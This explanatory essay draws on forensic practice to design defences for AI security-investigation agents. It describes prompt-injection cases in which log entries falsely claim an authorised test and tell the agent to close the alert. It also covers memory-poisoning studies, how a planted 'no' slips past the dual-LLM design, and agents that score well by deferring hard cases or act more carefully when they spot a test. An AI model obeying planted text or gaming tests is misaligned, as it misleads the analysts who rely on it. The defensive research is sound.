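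Thompson then put this examiner into a simple model of a legal system, along with an eyewitness who identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both identify the suspect. If the witness identifies the suspect but the fingerprint is inconclusive, it convicts half the time. Otherwise it acquits. When the examiner's threshold falls from 3 to 2, the conviction rate for guilty suspects rises from 62.4% to 74.4%, while the rate for innocent suspects roughly quadruples, from 1.6% to 6.3%.

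The model lowers the threshold for every suspect, whereas the objection concerns an examiner who lowers it only after hearing about other evidence. This difference doesn't affect the model's conviction rates, because a suspect whom the witness doesn't identify goes free whatever the threshold.

Whether a lower threshold is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how many suspects are guilty. Thompson scored each correct verdict +1, each wrongful acquittal −1 and each wrongful conviction −10. The table shows the total score per 100 suspects for different thresholds.

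| Threshold for a match | 10% of suspects guilty | 50% guilty | 90% guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.50 | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 2.00 | 33 | 40 | 47 |
| 1.75 | 15 | 32 | 49 |

If nine suspects in ten are guilty, the lowest threshold gives the best total, so the objection has some merit. Thompson replies that examiners are badly placed to take advantage of this. Their job is not to assess the whole case, and they usually learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be slanted. Lowering the threshold also puts innocent suspects at greater risk, even when it improves the total.

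Thompson offers the model to illustrate principles, and its conviction rates don't describe any real court. Researchers also know little about the thresholds examiners use in ordinary casework. But whatever the exact numbers, lowering the threshold makes a match weaker evidence whenever the two kinds of prints have overlapping bell-shaped distributions and the threshold lies in the overlap.

The case for giving an examiner context is even weaker when an attacker can write that context. An eyewitness helps in Thompson's model because witnesses pick out guilty suspects more often than innocent ones. A claim of authorisation in a web request isn't reliable in this way, because an intruder can write it as easily as a genuine tester and has more reason to. An agent that is more willing to close alerts after reading such a claim will make most of its extra mistakes on the alerts that matter.

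### When the evidence itself is suggestive

The 2015 LSU proposal sorts biasing information into five levels, according to how it reaches the examiner. Level 1 is the trace itself, level 2 is the reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprint, and level 3 is information about the case, such as a confession. Level 4 is expectations from experience, such as expecting the usual result after seeing many similar cases. Level 5 is the organisation and its culture, including pressure from the police.

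A case manager can deal with level 3, and sequential unmasking was designed for level 2. Level 1 is harder because the suggestive material is part of what the examiner has to study. A handwriting examiner who compares the shapes of letters in a threatening note will also read the threat. A voice examiner hears what the speaker says, and bloodstain patterns may reveal how violent the crime was.

Planted text is a level 1 problem, so a case manager can't hide the claim that the activity was an authorised test from an agent that has to examine the log entry containing it.

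LSU doesn't solve this problem either, and following it literally could make things worse. It has the examiner start with the trace, which is normally the safest place to start because traces such as fingerprints aren't made to persuade the examiner. But when a suspect has written the trace with the examiner in mind, the examiner starts with the suspect's version of events.

The expanded version partly solves this problem, because its criteria can apply to parts of a trace. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate crime-scene samples low for biasing power but note that the rating should sometimes be higher, as when a bite mark reveals that the crime was violent. A laboratory might show a handwriting examiner individual letters before the whole note. This would hide the threat at first, but also the spacing between words, which the examiner may need.

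### The web-server log in sequence

A log entry is easier to divide than a handwritten note because it already consists of separate fields. The sequence below, which has not been tested, illustrates how the method applies to the web-server example.

A program acting as case manager first gives the agent a narrow question: did anyone run commands through the web server, and what changed as a result? It leaves out the alert's severity score and any earlier verdict. Whether the company authorised the activity is a separate question for later.

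The agent then receives only facts that the company's own machines generated. These include the time of each request, the IP address it came from, and the status code, a number showing whether the server fulfilled the request. The agent also learns which files changed and when, and which programs the web server started. The program replaces each page address with a neutral label such as "page 12" because the visitor typed the address. It also replaces the names of new files with labels, since an intruder may have chosen them.

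The agent might find from these facts that a new file appeared in the upload folder at 02:14, that the server fulfilled eleven requests for it, and that a command program started after each one. It records these findings with high confidence. It might add, with moderate confidence, that the file is a web shell. The software saves this record where the agent can't edit it, much as the Dutch system locks an examiner's analysis.

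The agent now sees the text that visitors wrote for the first time, including the claim of an authorised test and the instruction to close the alert. It can add to its findings, but it must name the field each addition came from. The software compares the new version with the saved one and logs every difference. If the agent now describes the commands as routine testing, a reviewer can see that the visitor's text was the only new information it had.

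The limits on changes could depend on confidence, as Dror and colleagues suggested in 2015. Text written by visitors would not be enough to overturn a finding the agent had recorded with high confidence. To mark the activity as authorised, the agent would need support from a source that visitors can't write to, such as the company's register of tests.

The rule should be looser for text that makes an entry look worse, because some attacks are visible only in what the visitor wrote. A request that attempts SQL injection may have an ordinary time and status code, so the agent must be able to raise its suspicion after reading the full text. An attacker could exploit this to cause false alarms or frame somebody else. In Kim's experiment, planted text was much better at making innocent messages look suspicious than at making suspicious messages look innocent. A company may accept that risk for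 its web server, where a false alarm mainly wastes an analyst's time. A police force should be more reluctant, because the person under suspicion may be innocent.

An intruder who controls the server can tamper with machine-generated facts by altering timestamps or deleting log entries, so records that the server immediately sends to another machine are safer than those it keeps. Forging machine-generated facts consistently takes more skill than typing a sentence into a field, but a capable intruder may manage it.

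Linear sequential unmasking also doesn't stop the agent from obeying an instruction in the untrusted text once it reads it. The agent's first findings are preserved, but if it can close alerts, it may still close the one it is investigating. To prevent this, the software would have to remove the agent's ability to close alerts before revealing the text, or have a different model read the text, as in the dual-LLM design.

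The method is much harder to apply to a seized laptop. Most of the evidence may consist of messages, documents and notes, and the information available without reading them is mainly file sizes and timestamps, which the owner had years to change. Before reading a chat, an agent could record when someone apparently saved it, but it would still have to read the chat to learn whether it mattered.

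## Blind checking in the Houston crime laboratory

Case managers and sequential unmasking can prevent errors, but they don't measure how many remain. Nobody knows the true answer in most real cases, so an examiner who matches a bullet to the wrong gun may never find out. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, looks for such errors by slipping mock cases with known answers into ordinary casework and, in some cases, by having a second examiner repeat the work without knowing the first result.

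### Mock cases

Accredited laboratories give their examiners proficiency tests, which are samples with known answers, usually from a commercial supplier. Examiners nearly always know they are taking a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests.

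Many proficiency tests are also easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that the president of a major supplier has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Error rates on the company's firearms tests are usually 1% or less. In 2023 it sent out a harder one, in which none of the bullets came from the gun in question. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 19.2% of comparisons, not counting those involving one obviously different bullet. Some had assumed that at least one bullet had to match.

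The Houston laboratory began its mock cases in September 2015 with blood alcohol tests and later added drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA and digital evidence. A quality division, separate from the examiners, prepares each case. It invents a suspect, picks a street address from an online map, and gets a case number from the police records system. A drug case may contain drugs the police were about to destroy, and a digital case may contain a phone that staff have used for messages and web searches.

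The evidence then passes through the police property room like any other evidence, and the request for analysis appears to come from a real officer. The officer has agreed to this and receives a notice about the case, so that a follow-up question from the examiner doesn't expose the test. By 2018 the laboratory aimed to submit mock cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework.

Examiners notice small differences, which makes them hard to fool. Some recognised mock cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One examiner noticed that the fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody using it would hold it. Anyone who correctly reports a mock case receives a gift card, and anyone who guesses wrong pays a dollar.

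### Results and costs

By the end of 2018, Houston had submitted 973 blind controls and completed 901. Of those completed, 40 were blind verifications, in which the examiners knew about the check, and the other 861 were mock cases. Examiners spotted 51 of the mock cases, or about 6%, and 31 of those 51 were drug cases. Other examiners may have had suspicions they didn't report.

Hundl and colleagues rated every completed case satisfactory. The few unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the samples. For example, an analyst reported methamphetamine in what should have been pure cocaine because the quality staff had contaminated the sample.

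The mock cases still exposed two weaknesses in the laboratory's procedures. An analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, so the laboratory rewrote its instructions. In a drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work, so the laboratory added another check. A declared test of the drug analysis alone would not have revealed this oversight.

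A satisfactory result can also be an inconclusive answer, which the laboratory accepts when the evidence is poor. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock firearms cases completed by June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive, including 74% of those between items from different guns. The laboratory had deliberately made many cases difficult, so these rates don't describe its ordinary work. But an examiner who often declines to answer has fewer chances to be wrong, and an AI investigator could earn a perfect score in the same way by passing every difficult alert to a person.

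Supplies for the mock cases cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples, compared with about $28,000 for outside proficiency tests. Firearms supplies cost nothing. The main expense is probably labour, because Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Houston has continued the programme, with around 350 blind controls in 2025, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026). The blind controls supplement the proficiency tests that accreditation requires.

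### Checking without seeing the first result

In an ordinary firearms verification, the second examiner can see the first examiner's notes and conclusion. In a blind verification, the Houston laboratory hides both until the second examiner has recorded a conclusion. A manager then compares the two conclusions. If they differ, the examiners discuss the evidence in what the laboratory calls a consultation, and if they still can't agree, a third examiner analyses it independently.

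Eight of the 40 firearms blind verifications led to consultations, so the examiners disagreed at first in one case out of five. None went to a third examiner. Hundl and colleagues don't say who was right, and they give no disagreement rate for ordinary verification, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much the blinding mattered.

A European study of real firearms cases, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* (Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues, 2020), does make that comparison. It found that the odds of disagreement were about five times higher when the second examiner was blind. For example, if examiners disagreed in 5% of ordinary checks, they would disagree in about 21% of blind ones. Scurich and Albright add that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second, which suggests that some second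 examiners were deferring to a senior colleague.

Because nobody knew the true answers in these cases, the study can't show that blind checks caught more errors. But non-blind checks are known to have confirmed errors. In the 2023 bullet test, one examiner's false match went to a colleague who knew the conclusion and agreed with it. In a Rhode Island case, three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun, and Scientific American reports that non-blind verification compounded the mistake. Scurich and Albright consider such checks worse than ineffective because they look like independent confirmation.

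Fingerprint research estimates how many errors an independent examination would catch. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners pairs of prints whose true source the researchers knew. About seven months later, the researchers gave the examiners some of the same pairs again without telling them. They looked especially at false negatives, in which an examiner rules out a match between two prints from the same finger.

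Examiners repeated 30% of their own false negatives. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner would have repeated 19%. These examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared. If another examiner had independently checked every such decision, both examiners would have wrongly ruled out about 1.7% of the matching pairs.

When examiners changed their own false negatives, they usually didn't correct them. They called the comparison inconclusive about twice as often as they found the match. But even an inconclusive answer would give a laboratory reason to look at the comparison again.

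The 19% also shows that different examiners' errors are related. If they were independent, the second examiner would have repeated the error less than 9% of the time. Some pairs of prints evidently mislead many examiners, and hiding the first conclusion doesn't prevent this.

### A second model as the checker

A company can have a second model check an AI investigator's work. If the second model is given the first model's report, the verification isn't blind, and the first model's mistakes can spread to the second, as in a bias snowball. Human reviewers have a similar problem because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much.

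To make the check blind, the software can give the second model the original question and evidence, withhold the report, and compare the two answers after saving both. But the second model still reads any text that an attacker planted in the evidence, so the same attack could mislead it.

How much protection a second model adds depends on whether the same text fools both models. Suppose a planted claim deceives each model 5% of the time. It would deceive both only 0.25% of the time if the failures are independent, but 5% of the time if they always occur together, in which case the second model adds no protection.

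Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while 33% would be expected by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, so using a model from another company should help somewhat. However, more accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies.

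A more recent paper, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

A vote among many models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often went against it.

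Kim's 60% leaves out every question that the second model got right, so it isn't the share of the first model's errors that a second model misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that is more useful for a checker. Among all pairs of answers in which at least one model was wrong, it counts how often both gave the same wrong answer, which is an error that comparing the answers can't reveal.

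If two models can only call an alert an attack or a false alarm, they will give the same answer whenever both are wrong. Asking each model to list the commands that ran and the log fields it relied on makes differences between them easier to notice.

All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and planted text may have different effects. In Shah's tests, the same planted commands worked far more often on Llama than on Claude Sonnet, so a second model might well resist text that fooled the first. But attackers who adapt their text can test it on both models. Fooling both should be harder than fooling one, though these studies don't show how much harder.

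In one of Houston's mock cases, one examiner matched two bullets and the other called them inconclusive. After discussion, both settled on inconclusive, although the bullets had come from the same gun. The section manager thought this was reasonable because the bullets were badly distorted. If two models discuss a case, a planted claim that misled one may spread to the other, so it is safer for the software to keep both original answers and send the disagreement to a person.

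### Tools and separate evidence

A deterministic tool, which follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input, can provide a more independent check than another language model. In the web-server example, the tool could read the operating system's records and list every command program that the server started. The attacker's sentence about an authorised test wouldn't affect the list, because the tool doesn't interpret the sentence. If the agent reports that no commands ran and the tool lists eleven, the agent is wrong, however convincing its explanation.

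Such a program is useful only for narrow questions. It can show that the commands ran, but the company would still need its register of tests to know whether it had authorised them. The program may also have bugs that a specially made file can exploit. If the intruder deleted the relevant records, neither the program nor the agent will find the commands.

Separate evidence helps when records are missing or altered. A network device might have its own log of traffic to the server, which an intruder would also have to alter. Comparing that log with the server's can reveal that one of them is wrong, whereas having a second model read the same log only adds another opinion about the same source. Separate evidence can also correct a single model, as when gemma-4-12b saw the photographs and withdrew its claim about triceratopses.

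Simple programs cost little to run, so a company could use them on every alert. Blind checks by a second model or a person cost more, so the company might reserve them for a random sample of the alerts its agent closes. Closed alerts resemble the exclusions in the fingerprint study because a mistake in either usually ends the investigation. Random selection also keeps an attacker from knowing which closures will be checked.

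### Test injections in live work

A company could adapt Houston's mock cases by adding known injections to its agent's live work. A team separate from the agent's developers would simulate an attack on a server and plant text in some of the resulting log entries. Some of these entries could contain an instruction with a harmless, recognisable effect, such as adding a certain tag to the case. Others should contain only a false claim.

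The team would write down the correct verdict beforehand. It would check whether the agent closed the alert, followed the instruction or repeated the claim as fact in its summary. It should also run the same simulated attack without the planted text. If the agent also misses the attack without the text, the text may not have caused the failure.

Breitinger and colleagues suggest planting an instruction just before an investigation, which mainly tests the agent. Planting instructions in live work also tests the filters, the log search and the analyst who reads the report. It might reveal that the agent correctly flagged the planted text but nobody looked at the flag, much as Houston's drug case revealed the overlooked box.

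The tests need to look like real work, because an agent might recognise a test from a server with "test" in its name or a run of consecutive case numbers, and handle those alerts more carefully than usual. The team could borrow details from old incidents, as Houston uses drugs from old cases. Spotting a mock case spoils the test in Houston, but an agent should notice planted text, so its test is spoiled only if it notices something that a real attack would lack.

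The company also has to keep invented incidents out of its real records. The Houston laboratory limits its mock fingerprints to a local database and keeps its mock DNA profiles out of the national one. The security team should likewise remove its planted claims from any memory the agent uses in later cases. It should also plant only instructions that would do no harm if the agent obeyed them.

Failing a test is more informative than passing it. Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument. Passing doesn't guarantee that the instrument will measure accurately in the field, but a failure undermines any claim to accuracy. If an agent obeys even one planted instruction, the company knows that its own system has the weakness and can study how the failure happened.

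A longer run of passes is stronger evidence that an agent rarely fails. If an agent has a failure rate of p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible after n passes and no failures. After 100 straight passes, the true rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.21%, the rate OpenAI reported from its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, would take about 1,400 straight passes.

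A company with a thousand alerts a day could run that many tests in a month by seeding them at Houston's 5% rate. But rewordings of one trick are not independent tests, and the calculation covers only the kinds of text the team thought to plant, not text that an attacker has adapted to the agent. The company also has to restart the count whenever it changes the model, its prompt or its tools.

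## The Heilbronn swabs and the control of contaminated evidence

Blind checks can catch an examiner who misreads the evidence, but not an error that was in the evidence before any examiner saw it. Two laboratories that test the same swab will find the same DNA, whether it comes from a murderer or from the person who packed the swab. Because of such an error, police in three countries spent years looking for a woman who had committed none of the crimes they were investigating.

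### The woman at forty crime scenes

On 25 April 2007, someone shot and killed police officer Michèle Kiesewetter in her patrol car in Heilbronn, a town in southern Germany, and severely wounded her colleague. In *Das Phantom von Heilbronn*, Lipphardt (2017) uses the police files to describe the investigation. On 31 May, DNA from the scene matched several traces in the national database, all from the same unknown woman.

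The oldest trace came from a murder in May 1993, and the series eventually covered 40 places in Germany, France and Austria, according to DW's *Shadow of a Killer* (2009). Time reported that police had found the woman's DNA on a biscuit, a heroin syringe and a stolen car. She seemed to have committed at least three murders and many break-ins, but nobody had ever seen her at a crime scene.

Five task forces and six prosecutors' offices in three German states searched for her, according to members of parliament whose questions appear in the German government's written reply, *Pannen bei der Erhebung und Auswertung von DNA-Daten* (2009). Police offered €300,000 for information and took comparison samples from 3,104 women. The search took nearly 20,000 working hours and cost about €25 million, according to *16 Years of Following False Clues*, a leaflet from Germany's metrology institute (PTB)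 that bases these figures on press reports.

Police discovered the mistake while investigating the case of a missing asylum seeker who they believed had died in a fire. They found the woman's DNA in his file, but a new sample from his fingerprint card did not contain it. On 27 March 2009, officials announced that the DNA belonged to an innocent woman at a Bavarian packaging company that helped produce the cotton swabs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *‘Phantom killer’ was actually DNA mix-up*.

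### Why more testing strengthened the error

As police tested more samples, they found the woman's DNA more often, and each new match seemed to confirm that she existed. But contaminated swabs would also produce more matches as police used more of them, so the growing count couldn't show which explanation was right. If one swab in 250 carried the worker's DNA, for example, police would get about 40 matches from 10,000 swabs and about 80 from 20,000.

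More advanced tests didn't help either. In July 2007 an Austrian laboratory tested the DNA for geographic origin and found a type that is more common in Eastern Europe and the neighbouring part of Russia. The result may well have been accurate for the woman who had touched the swabs, but the Heilbronn police used it to narrow their search for a killer.

The investigators also changed their theory to fit the DNA. Profilers had first suspected local criminals with a grudge against the police. After the database matches, they described a highly mobile woman who lived off crime, according to Lipphardt. The crimes had little in common and were far apart. This could have made the police doubt that one person committed them all, but the profilers treated it as evidence of a wandering life.

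Some officials suspected contamination and, DW reports, had been looking into it since April 2008. Police tested hundreds of unused swabs and found no contamination. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because if one swab in 250 is contaminated, a test of 300 has a 30% chance of finding none. Contamination may also affect some batches and not others.

Swabs from a different supplier would have been a better test, because only the contamination theory predicts that the woman's DNA would stop turning up when the swabs changed. Police in Bavaria, which is next to many of the crime scenes, bought their swabs from another factory and never found her DNA.

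### Blanks, elimination databases and cleaner swabs

A blank, or negative control, is a sample that should contain no DNA, such as an unused swab. The laboratory puts it through the same steps as the evidence, so any DNA in it must come from the materials, the equipment or the staff.

*Introducing a Rapid DNA Analysis Procedure for Crime Scene Samples*, a Dutch field experiment, shows how useful a blank can be. The researchers put a swab from a cigarette butt in one lane of a test cartridge and left four lanes empty. The cigarette lane gave no profile, but an empty lane gave an almost complete profile of an unknown man. They found no match among the profiles of possible contaminators, including the manufacturer's employees, or in a criminal database. The blank showed that something was wrong, though the researchers could not trace the source. If the same profile had appeared in the cigarette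 lane, it would have looked like the smoker's.

An elimination database holds the profiles of people who might leave DNA on evidence by accident, such as laboratory staff, police officers and workers who make swabs. The laboratory compares each new profile with the database before reporting a result. Nogel (2026), in *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases*, reports that Austrian laboratories found 347 contamination incidents in about 46,000 samples over 17 years, or 0.75%. Nearly a tenth of the police officers in the database had contaminated a sample at least once. In Norway, researchers compared the profiles of 51 officers with about 25,500 old samples and found 16 previously undetected cases of contamination.

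These databases only help with people who are in them. A match doesn't prove contamination, since a police officer can commit a crime. Nogel recommends treating a match as a quality alert and checking whether the person attended the scene, handled the item or could have contaminated that batch of materials.

Laboratories also handle crime-scene samples and suspects' reference samples separately. The Forensic Science Regulator's *DNA contamination controls* (2026), the current British guidance, suggests separate rooms and equipment. A suspect's reference sample usually contains plenty of DNA, and a tiny amount of it on a weak crime-scene sample could create a false match.

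The Heilbronn swabs were sterile, as the police had specified, but sterilisation kills microbes and usually leaves DNA behind. Sullivan (2021), writing for Britain's police forensic network, says the only truly effective treatment is ethylene oxide, a gas that alters DNA so that laboratories can no longer copy it. ISO 18385, an international standard published in 2016, sets production requirements for swabs and other supplies used in forensic DNA work. Under the British rules, a laboratory that buys supplies meeting this standard doesn't have to test each batch itself, though it should still check the supplier's quality data. The standard reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it, and the German government had said in 2009 that completely DNA-free supplies would remain impossible.

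All these controls depend on provenance, the origin of a sample and everything that touched it, because a contaminating DNA profile looks like any other. If the same profile turns up in two batches, one sample may have contaminated the other, or the same person may have been at both scenes. The Forensic Science Regulator tells laboratories to compare batch numbers, processing dates and equipment, and to consider whether one person could have left DNA in both places.

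The guidance also tells scientists to be suspicious of results that don't fit the circumstances of the case. The case manager can check this after the analysis by asking whether it makes sense that this person's DNA was there, so those circumstances can still be kept from the analyst.

### Write blockers, hashes and custody logs

Digital examiners also need to keep outside material out of evidence. Connecting a seized disk to an ordinary computer can change the disk, because the operating system may update timestamps or write files of its own. A write blocker, connected between the two, lets the computer read the disk but not write to it. The examiner copies the disk through the write blocker, stores the original and examines a working copy, so a mistake damages only the copy.

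A cryptographic hash function shows whether a copy is still identical to the original. It turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. The examiner records the hash when police seize the disk, and anyone can recalculate it later. The chain-of-custody log can include the hash at each handover.

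For example, suppose a suspect creates a text file on 10 January. In it, the suspect claims that a security team has reviewed a folder of photographs and found nothing illegal, and tells any AI tool to skip that folder. Police seize the laptop on 3 March, copy the disk and record the file's hash. On 20 June, just before an AI investigator opens the file on a working copy, the software recalculates the hash, and it matches.

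The match proves, for all practical purposes, that the file has not changed since 3 March, so no police officer added the instruction and no faulty disk damaged the text. But the false claim and the instruction were already in the file on that date. The calculation uses only the file's bytes, so a match does not show whether the file's claims are true, who wrote it, whether the suspect changed its date before the seizure, or what a model will do after reading it.

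A matching hash could even make matters worse if the software shows the agent the label "verified". The label "unchanged since 3 March" is safer because it is harder to mistake for a judgement of the contents.

A custody log can't reveal contamination that happened before the log began. The Heilbronn samples could have had perfect records from the moment an officer opened each packet, but a factory worker's DNA was already on the swabs. If the log had also recorded each swab's manufacturer and batch, someone could have checked whether her DNA appeared only on swabs from particular manufacturers or batches.

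### Contaminated memory

Read-only tools keep an agent from altering the evidence, much as a write blocker does. The agent's memory usually has no such protection, because the agent is supposed to write there. Developers add memory so an agent can use what it learned in earlier work, such as which internet addresses belong to the company's contractors.

*MemoryDojo (2026)*, a test of poisoned memory, describes the process in two formulas. Before session *t*, the software uses the user's request for that session, *x*ₜ, to retrieve relevant memories from the existing store, *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). Afterwards it updates the store, *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ), where *τ*ₜ is the record of everything that happened in the session, including tool results. The functions *ρ* and *U* stand for whatever retrieval and updating methods the system uses.

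An attacker who controls one tool result in session 3 controls part of *τ*₃. That text can then enter *M*₃, return as part of *c*₄ and influence session 4, whose record goes into *M*₄. The attacker doesn't need to alter the memory software or any later evidence. Deleting the original entry may not remove its influence, since later sessions may have saved conclusions based on it.

Memory therefore lets bias snowball across separate cases. In the web-server example, the first agent might save a note that an address belongs to authorised testers. Three weeks later, a second agent retrieves the note, closes another alert from the same address and records that the address has now been harmless twice. Each use of the contaminated note seems to add evidence, as each use of the contaminated swabs did.

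In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents and web pages could make AI assistants save false memories about their users. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. The attack works only if the assistant later retrieves the memory and acts on it, so the overall success rate may be much lower. The assistants were also not acting as investigators, which might be more careful about what they save.

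Some systems' memories are easier to poison than others. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. But Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a single entry can have a lasting effect. They found that agents designed to save and retrieve more freely are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning.

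One precaution is to check each entry before saving it, much as Nogel wants laboratory software to block a DNA profile from the national database until someone has checked it for contamination. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks are much less effective against attacks more complicated than a plainly corrupted entry. An attacker can spread false information over several entries that each look harmless, or write an entry that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

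Separate handling may therefore protect agents better than a filter alone. Each case can have its own memory, which the software closes when the case ends. A statement would enter the shared store only after a person or a fixed program confirmed it against a source outside the evidence, such as the company's list of contractors. Agents would lose some useful experience, because much of what they learn has no such confirmation.

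A company can also run a blank, giving the agent an invented alert with nothing unusual in its evidence but leaving its normal memory and tools in place. If the agent's report mentions an authorised test, the idea must have come from somewhere other than the evidence. A blank contains no planted text, unlike the seeded injection tests modelled on Houston's mock cases, so it can reveal contamination that nobody knew to look for. One clean result means little, though, because the agent retrieves different memories for different alerts.

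### Withdrawing everything that rests on one item

The contamination continued to affect the Heilbronn investigation after it was discovered. In April 2009, weeks after the announcement about the swabs, the task force was still asking intelligence agencies for information about travelling families, whom it suspected partly because of the DNA. Some surveillance of Roma families continued into the summer, according to Lipphardt, who blames prejudice as well as excessive faith in DNA. Reinhold Gall, a state interior minister, rejected the accusation of discriminatory motives. Kiesewetter's killers were members of the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi terrorist group.

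The police had withdrawn the DNA match but not every suspicion based on it. An AI investigator could avoid this mistake by recording the source of every statement, including any earlier statement that statement was based on. The records from the web-server case might look like this.

| Label | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A | A visitor wrote that the activity was an authorised test | Web log, user-agent field |
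| B | The address belongs to authorised testers | A |
| C | The web server started a command program eleven times | Operating system's process records |
| D | The eleven commands were part of a test | B and C |
| E | The later alert from this address was a false alarm | B |

Suppose the company then learns that it never authorised a test. The software withdraws the statement that the address belongs to testers and follows the links to everything that relied on it. The explanation of the commands and the verdict on the later alert lose their support, so the company reopens both alerts. The count of eleven commands stands because it came from other records. The first statement is also still true, because a visitor did write those words. The error came when an agent dropped "a visitor wrote that" and saved the claim as a fact.

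Some conclusions will have other support, so the software shouldn't delete every conclusion it finds. It can run the agent again on the same evidence without the withdrawn statement and check whether it reaches the same conclusion, much as the police sampled the fingerprint card again. DNA laboratories can't always repeat a test. SWGDAM, a group of North American forensic scientists, publishes model wording for reports. Under that wording, the laboratory offers no conclusion when contamination may affect a whole batch and no material remains for a new test (SWGDAM, 2026). Digital evidence doesn't get used up, so an agent can usually try again.

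The records can also help find contamination nobody has noticed. After the Heilbronn case, the German federal police searched their database for other series of matching traces and asked local investigators whether each series was plausible. A company could similarly list the memory entries that have led its agents to close the most alerts, then check where those entries came from. If one web visitor's sentence supports 200 closures, it deserves attention even if every closure looks reasonable.

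All this depends on complete records of what influenced each statement. An agent may cite the process records when the visitor's claim also influenced its answer, and neither the agent nor anyone else can be sure which text led to the answer. The software could record everything in the context window when the agent wrote each statement. That would catch hidden influences, but after a long investigation nearly every statement would be linked to nearly every log entry, and withdrawing one entry would put the whole case in doubt. The links would be more useful if sessions were shorter and contained less text, or if software automatically tracked which data each step used.

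## The dual-LLM design

An agent that records the source of every statement can undo a mistake later, but it may still obey a planted instruction as soon as it reads one. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed preventing this by splitting the agent into two models. The model that can act never reads untrusted text. A second model, which can't act, reads it instead.

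### Two models and a program between them

The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools. It reads only trusted text, mostly from the user. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, web pages or log entries, and has no tools. Willison assumed that an attacker might take full control of the quarantined model at any moment, so the rest of the system has to stay safe even if that happens.

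An ordinary program, which Willison calls the Controller, connects the two models. It runs tools for the privileged model, sends text to the quarantined model, and stores the results in named variables. The privileged model receives the variables' names but not their contents. It can still instruct the Controller to have VAR1 summarised or to show VAR2 to the user.

The quarantined model's output also stays hidden from the privileged model in variables. A model that has read a planted instruction may repeat it in a summary, and the privileged model might obey it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The Controller can pass the answer on after checking that it is exactly one of those categories, because the privileged model then reads no words that the attacker wrote.

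Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

### The web-server alert, message by message

Suppose an analyst asks the agent to investigate the web-shell alert, close it if it is a false alarm, and otherwise block the address responsible. The Controller passes this task to the privileged model, which requests the log entries from around the time of the alert and names the result LOG. The Controller runs the search, stores the entries, and reports only that LOG is ready.

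The privileged model then writes the question "Does LOG show an attack?" and limits the answers to "yes", "no" and "can't tell". The Controller replaces the name LOG with the log entries and sends the question to the quarantined model. The quarantined model is the first to read the visitor's claim that this was an authorised test and the instruction to close the alert.

If the quarantined model follows the instruction, it may write a request to close the alert. But it has no tool for closing alerts, and the Controller rejects any reply other than the three allowed answers.

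If the quarantined model detects the attack, it returns "yes". The privileged model then requests the attack's source address, and the Controller stores the reply as ADDRESS. The privileged model instructs the Controller to block ADDRESS at the firewall, without receiving the address itself. It also requests a summary for the analyst, which the Controller stores and displays in the same way.

But the claim about an authorised test may lead the quarantined model to answer "no". The Controller confirms that "no" is an allowed answer and passes it on, and the privileged model closes the alert, as the analyst asked. The attack succeeds without any component breaking a rule. A planted instruction to answer "no" would have the same effect.

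### Planning before reading

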